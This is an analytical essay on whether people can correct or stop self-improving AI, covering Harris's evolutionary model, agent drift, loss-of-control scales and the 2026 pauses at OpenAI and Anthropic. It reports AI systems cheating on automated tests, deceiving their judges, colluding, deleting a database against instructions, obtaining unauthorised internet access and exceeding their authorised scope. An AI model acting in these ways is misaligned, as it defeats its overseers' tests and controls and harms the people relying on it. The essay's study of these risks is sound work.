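Real-world feedback can correct some errors without anyone looking for them, but it corrects small ones slowly. In Lo and Zhao's model of agents that improve themselves towards a mistaken target, a competing lineage with the right behaviour eventually takes over because it reproduces faster. Its advantage is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error makes the takeover about four times slower. The correction occurs only if a lineage with the right behaviour still exists.

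### A theory of self-designing AIs

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks what happens when people choose which systems reproduce but the systems design their own descendants. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. Harris instead imagines an infinite tree of programs in which every branch leads to new designs and no program ever recurs. Two quantities govern the process:

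- The design probabilities, which give the chance that a particular program produces each possible descendant. They follow mechanically from the program, and people do not control them.
- Fitness, which is the amount of computing power that people allocate to a program's descendants.

Harris proves that giving more computing power to better programs need not produce steady improvement. If each program can produce only one design, and that design is worse than its parent, fitness falls forever whatever people prefer, because they can choose only among the programs that exist.

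Nor does the best program today necessarily have the most descendants later. Suppose program X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Y has a fitness of 1 and descendants with a fitness of 2. These are the sizes of the two lineages:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage of X | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lineage of Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

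The long-run outcome depends on a lineage's average growth per generation, which Harris calls the lineage exponent. It is 1 for X and 2 for Y. A developer who tested only the two original programs would have chosen X, whose lineage grows more slowly.

Fitness converges to the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. Locked copies preserve whatever the process has achieved, much like the archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine. If fitness has no upper limit, a new program can be so successful that its descendants vastly outnumber all the older locked copies, and many of those descendants may be useless.

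High fitness is good for people only to the extent that it matches what they want. Harris considers a case in which people judge the programs, and a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its ability to deceive the judges. Under the same two conditions, evolution maximises both. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3. A program with the maximum of both has a fitness of 13, while an equally capable honest program has a fitness of 10. If both types started in equal numbers and produced only offspring of their own type, there would be about 14 deceptive programs for every honest one after ten generations.

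Harris tentatively recommends basing reproduction on automatic measures, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, to remove the reward for deceiving people. He accepts that programs could still exploit faults in the measure. Past automatic tests suggest that this is a serious weakness. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently under an automatic test, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks scored by software. Many things people want from AI, such as honest advice, also have no automatic measure.

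The result about deception depends on its assumptions. Harris adds the benefits of capability and deception together and treats the two as evolving independently. If judges caught enough deceivers, selection would work against deception, as Boudry argued. His model also leaves out communication between programs, merging of their code, and adjustment of their designs to how people behave. Real developers and AI systems do all of these things, so the theory is more useful for identifying which guarantees fail than for forecasting what will happen.

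### Agents that drift from their own experience

A system can depart from its training without building a new model. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied agents whose prompts included a record of their earlier actions and rewards. The agents' parameters stayed the same, but each round gave them more experience to draw on.

In one experiment, agents solved mathematics problems either by reasoning directly, at a cost of 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers had trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the tool, with two common methods known as DPO and GRPO. They then gave the agents up to five easy problems before testing them on hard ones:

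| Model | Tool use on hard problems, after 0 and 5 easy ones | Accuracy on hard problems, after 0 and 5 easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% → 47% | 33% → 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% → 25% | 55% → 50% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59% → 29% | 62% → 49% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57% → 17% | 59% → 45% |

The two trained versions started out more accurate than the original model and ended up slightly less accurate. Avoiding the tool made sense on easy problems, where it would have had to raise accuracy by about 42 percentage points to be worth the extra half unit, compared with 10 points on hard problems. The agents correctly learned to avoid the tool on easy problems but also avoided it on hard ones, which is closer to goal misgeneralisation than to the "self-interested" drift that Han and colleagues describe.

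The results of the second experiment resembled the tipping points in the naming game. Eight agents chose whether to collude, after training that discouraged it. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent; otherwise it shrank by 20 per cent. Agents that did not collude kept what they had. When success required two or four colluders, collusion spread over three rounds. In one run it went from five agents to seven and then to all eight. When success required six or eight, early failures made the agents less likely to collude, and collusion often nearly disappeared.

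Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods give limited protection against such drift, though one of their experiments had a more encouraging result. Groups of agents bargained over a number, with some assigned to raise it and others to lower it. Over six rounds, a model trained with DPO kept to its role fairly consistently, while the version without this training departed from it more and more.

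All these agents were built on fairly small or older models, and the tests were short. Since the parameters did not change, a developer could undo the drift by deleting the record. Deleting it would no longer be enough if the developer had used the record to train a successor.

### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how staff first wrote all the code themselves, then used chatbots for short snippets, and now use agents that write and edit whole files. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) notes that the share was below 5 per cent before the company released a preview of its coding agent, and that code output per person had risen eightfold. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they measure the quantity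 of code. If writing the code that Claude now writes used to take 40 per cent of researchers' time, and Claude did it instantly, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The paper responds to a common view among researchers that AI can now contribute to advanced research by itself, but picks only the low-hanging fruit. Counting the apples the robot picks would overstate its contribution if people still had to climb for the rest.

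At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows how much researchers use agents, but not how much faster the research goes.

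The evidence on overall speed is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, increases the productivity of AI research. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if the increase were at least 15 per cent, and estimate that it has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9 per cent per point compounds to a 2.4-fold increase, and 15 per cent to a fourfold one.

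In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It relies partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The return also seems to be rising, and the two authors say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. However, past gains in efficiency depended on growing supplies of computing power, which shortages of electricity or money could limit.

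Automating even a high share of the work need not accelerate progress by itself, because the remaining work can delay everything else. People still decide which systems get computing resources, so they control fitness in Harris's sense. They could keep that power even if AI did all the research. To use it well, they would need tests that do not depend on the systems being tested, and none of these figures measures how much of the testing AI already does.

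## Whether people can correct, pause or stop the process

Whoever decides which AI systems get computing resources can also decide to give them none. Whether people could do this in time depends partly on what has gone wrong. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that a chatbot getting round one of its restrictions is technically a loss of control, while other writers use the term for human extinction.

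### Degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, placed such events on a single scale. They distinguish severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) from persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were specific enough for anyone to estimate the cost. They used this cost as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, and converted it to a score:

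score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion).

| Event | Cost | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a company's database, and staff restore it | $100,000 (assumed) | 34 | Deviation |
| Threshold for an event of national importance | $1.4 billion | 62 | Boundary |
| Least costly of the 12 scenarios | $30 billion | 71 | Bounded loss of control |
| Human extinction | $550 trillion | 100 | Strict loss of control |

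The first row is based on a real case in which the agent was told to change nothing, but the cost is invented. The threshold comes from a US government risk assessment. In eight of the 12 scenarios, classed as bounded, people can eventually contain the damage at great cost, and the other four end in extinction.

Because the scale is logarithmic, extinction scores less than three times as high as the deleted database, although it costs 5.5 billion times as much. Using one number for both severity and persistence also hides cases where they differ. The Conficker worm, for example, persisted for years after its makers abandoned it, even if it was no longer doing much damage.

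The Hugging Face attack counts as a deviation unless it cost more than $1.4 billion. It ended before OpenAI detected it, so its short duration is not evidence that people could have stopped it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments' main reference on the subject, defines loss of control more narrowly. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the Report counts only scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a scenario would require systems that have the necessary abilities, tend to use them against people's intentions, and operate in a setting that gives them enough access and permissions. In February 2026 the Report found early forms of these abilities only in laboratory tests, where models usually failed in basic ways or were easy to catch. There was too little evidence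 to tell how the risk would grow.

The incidents that summer took place on real networks, so part of this assessment is out of date. But the attack still falls well short of the Report's definition, because OpenAI regained control of its agents.

Control can fail even when the off switch works. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted a method that engineers use to find hazards in aircraft and other safety-critical systems. It treats the people in charge as the controller in a feedback loop and asks how each part of the loop could fail. A controller may fail to act, act unnecessarily, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. Applied to AI, the method gives several reasons why people might not switch a system off:

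- They depend on it, or powerful people profit from it.
- They have relaxed the safeguards because no accident has happened yet.
- They wrongly believe that it is doing what they intended.
- It acts faster than they can respond.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on one imaginary case, an intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chat messages for bomb threats. Their list of failures is therefore a guide to what to check, but it doesn't show how often each one happens.

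### Whether designers ever had control

The engineer Edward Lee thinks people cannot lose control of technology because they never had it. In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), he recalls that for most of his 40-year career he believed the software he wrote resulted from his own decisions, a belief he now calls digital creationism. He thinks programming languages, libraries and other people's programs shaped his software more than he did, and that its success depended at least as much on the culture into which he released it. In his view, engineers supply the mutations in an evolutionary process that nobody directs.

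Lee quotes the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that every fishing boat in Brittany is a copy of another. A badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it and only seaworthy designs remain. Lee's modern example is privacy law, which was meant to change how companies behave. He argues that it mostly produced pop-ups and small print, because users knowingly give up their privacy anyway.

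Lee is probably right about where designs come from, but control requires only that people can reliably achieve attainable goals, not that they invent every part of the result. A sheep breeder designs no mutations but can forecast roughly how much more wool the next generation will grow. A Breton boatbuilder could copy whichever boat caught the most fish, even if none of the others had sunk. Regulators can select on a larger scale. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though refrigerators, aerosols and many other products depended on them.

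Lee comes close to accepting this. He thinks governments can nudge technology with incentives and penalties, just as gentle nudges can redirect a supertanker. But a captain who can reliably nudge a supertanker into port controls it. The disagreement is then about how reliably governments can nudge technology, and privacy law is a fair example of their failing to do so. The ozone agreement also had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were available, and a chemical plant was much harder to copy than a file of model parameters.

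### Collingridge's dilemma

Regulators also have a timing problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose it costs $1 million to withdraw an AI system in its first year, and the cost doubles every year as more businesses rely on it. The system will do $20 million of harm, but nobody can tell until its seventh year. Withdrawing it then costs $64 million, so people may reasonably accept the harm, although they could have avoided it for $1 million in the first year.

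Collingridge recommended keeping technologies easy to change, so that people could correct mistakes they had failed to predict. If the businesses in the example held the cost of withdrawal at $5 million by keeping a substitute ready, withdrawing the system in the seventh year would still be worthwhile. But keeping a substitute costs money every year, and competitors without one can charge less.

Developers routinely replace one AI model with another, so an individual model rarely becomes entrenched. In this respect, AI is easier to change than most technologies. It is harder for an organisation to stop using AI for a task when nobody on its staff remembers how to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that fixing problems after deployment disrupts operations, and that current measures for doing so have limited effect. Open-weight models are difficult to correct from the day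 of release, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Gradual disempowerment

Dependence can reduce people's power even if no system malfunctions. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues describe how this could happen to a whole society:

1. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and audiences.
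2. AI becomes cheaper or better in these roles, and institutions that use it outcompete those that do not.
3. Institutions then need people less, so people have less bargaining power.
4. Losses in one area make losses in another harder to correct. For example, companies that earn most of their money from AI can lobby for laws that favour them, while workers can no longer strike effectively against those laws.

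Suppose a government gets half of its revenue from taxes on wages, so a general strike would threaten half of its income. If AI takes over 80 per cent of that work and taxes on AI companies replace the lost revenue, the same strike would threaten only a tenth. The government would then have less financial reason to treat its citizens well, though it may still do so.

One objection is that institutions already serve many people they do not need, such as pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners benefit from living among workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, since their governments depend less on taxing citizens. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can last even when a government depends less on its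 citizens, though the evidence is limited because Norway still needs its people to work.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and laws take time to change. They compare it to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factory owners had to reorganise their buildings and work around it. They also expect more and more people to work at supervising AI, using methods such as audits, fail-safes and limits on access, none of which requires a complete solution to the problem of giving AI the right goals.

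Voters will have a dozen or so elections in which to respond if the need for human labour fades over 50 years, but perhaps only one if it fades over five. Slow adoption would therefore make gradual disempowerment easier to correct, but it would not remove the mechanism behind it, and people could still fail to act because each step seemed small.

Slow adoption also gives little protection against failures inside a laboratory. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began during one of OpenAI's own tests.

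Stix and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about some remedies. They recommend giving each AI system only the access and permissions its task requires, and keeping AI out of some high-stakes settings altogether. But they are much less optimistic about the outcome. They expect economic and military pressure to loosen these limits over time, and think society is highly likely to face a serious loss-of-control threat at some point.

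### The pauses of 2026

People often claim that nobody can stop AI development. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of it:

| What the company stopped | For how long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in August | Safer training environments and more monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI's decision, after smaller runs and tests |
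| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Software repairs and tighter limits on internet access |
| OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Still in force in early December |

Anthropic also disclosed in August, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The companies chose what to stop and when to resume in all of these pauses, without orders from any outside body.

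OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August pause: the Hugging Face incident, and early signs that the model later released as GPT-6 Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. The pause led to changes that should make correction faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff cannot show that a serious alert is false within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored work. Pausing within an hour would have been soon enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, but would be too late for a worm as fast as Slammer.

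The second pause began after a research model gained internet access that it was not supposed to have. During the pause, OpenAI used other agents to test its defences, and it repaired the new weaknesses they found before resuming. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* (2026). In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further faults in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the faults affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

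OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in September. It released the next version about seven weeks later, so the decision held back only one model. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Anthropic say that some unreleased models are harder to control and may never reach the public. The companies have discussed keeping such models in the laboratory or halting training of more advanced ones, but neither has announced a general stop. Anthropic concedes that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk.

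### Whether Anthropic's delay shows restraint

Anthropic's chief executive announced the November delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before training its next generation of models. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

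Smaller research projects have continued, which makes up for some of the lost time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are making the same move. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

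Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders cannot check any of this, because nobody else saw the original schedule and Anthropic will decide for itself when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, the company released new models on 9 November and sold shares to the public ten days later. But the blogger believes Anthropic did postpone something, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The post also cites Amodei's statement in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months.

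Anthropic also waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors, except for safety and security research. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would leave each model available for this work for 88 per cent of the time before the next one arrived. A 60-day wait would leave 50 per cent, and a 90-day wait 25 per cent. The company could still use its older models during the wait, so even a 90-day wait would slow the loop without stopping it.

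These delays show that developers are technically able to stop and will sometimes accept a commercial cost to do so, but not that a company would stop for years or while its rivals gained a decisive lead.

### Pledges, laws and treaties

The voluntary commitments of 2026 gave nobody outside the companies the power to stop development. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic delayed its next model in November anyway, so the policy was a poor guide to what it would do. Since no pledge required the delay, the company could also end it when it chose.

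In September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links to an open letter on pacing the frontier by employees of the leading laboratories. The letter cannot halt a training run, but the people who carry out the runs can refuse to work. This power will shrink as AI does more of the research, as in gradual disempowerment.

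Amodei now argues that only legislation can ensure that every company complies. His proposals include independent evaluators inside each company and a regulator that can ban the release of a model it considers too dangerous. Such a regulator could stop an unwilling company, and nobody did that in 2026. These are still proposals, and an American law would not bind developers in China.

Amodei also writes that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that the United States should pause research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate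 an international slowdown. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the United States could slow down alone for about that long before losing its lead. If a year of extra work would make advanced AI safe, American law might be enough. Lifland thinks it will take many years, which would make an agreement with China necessary. Neither has a reliable way to estimate the time, because nobody knows how to make a system safe when it is much more capable than people.
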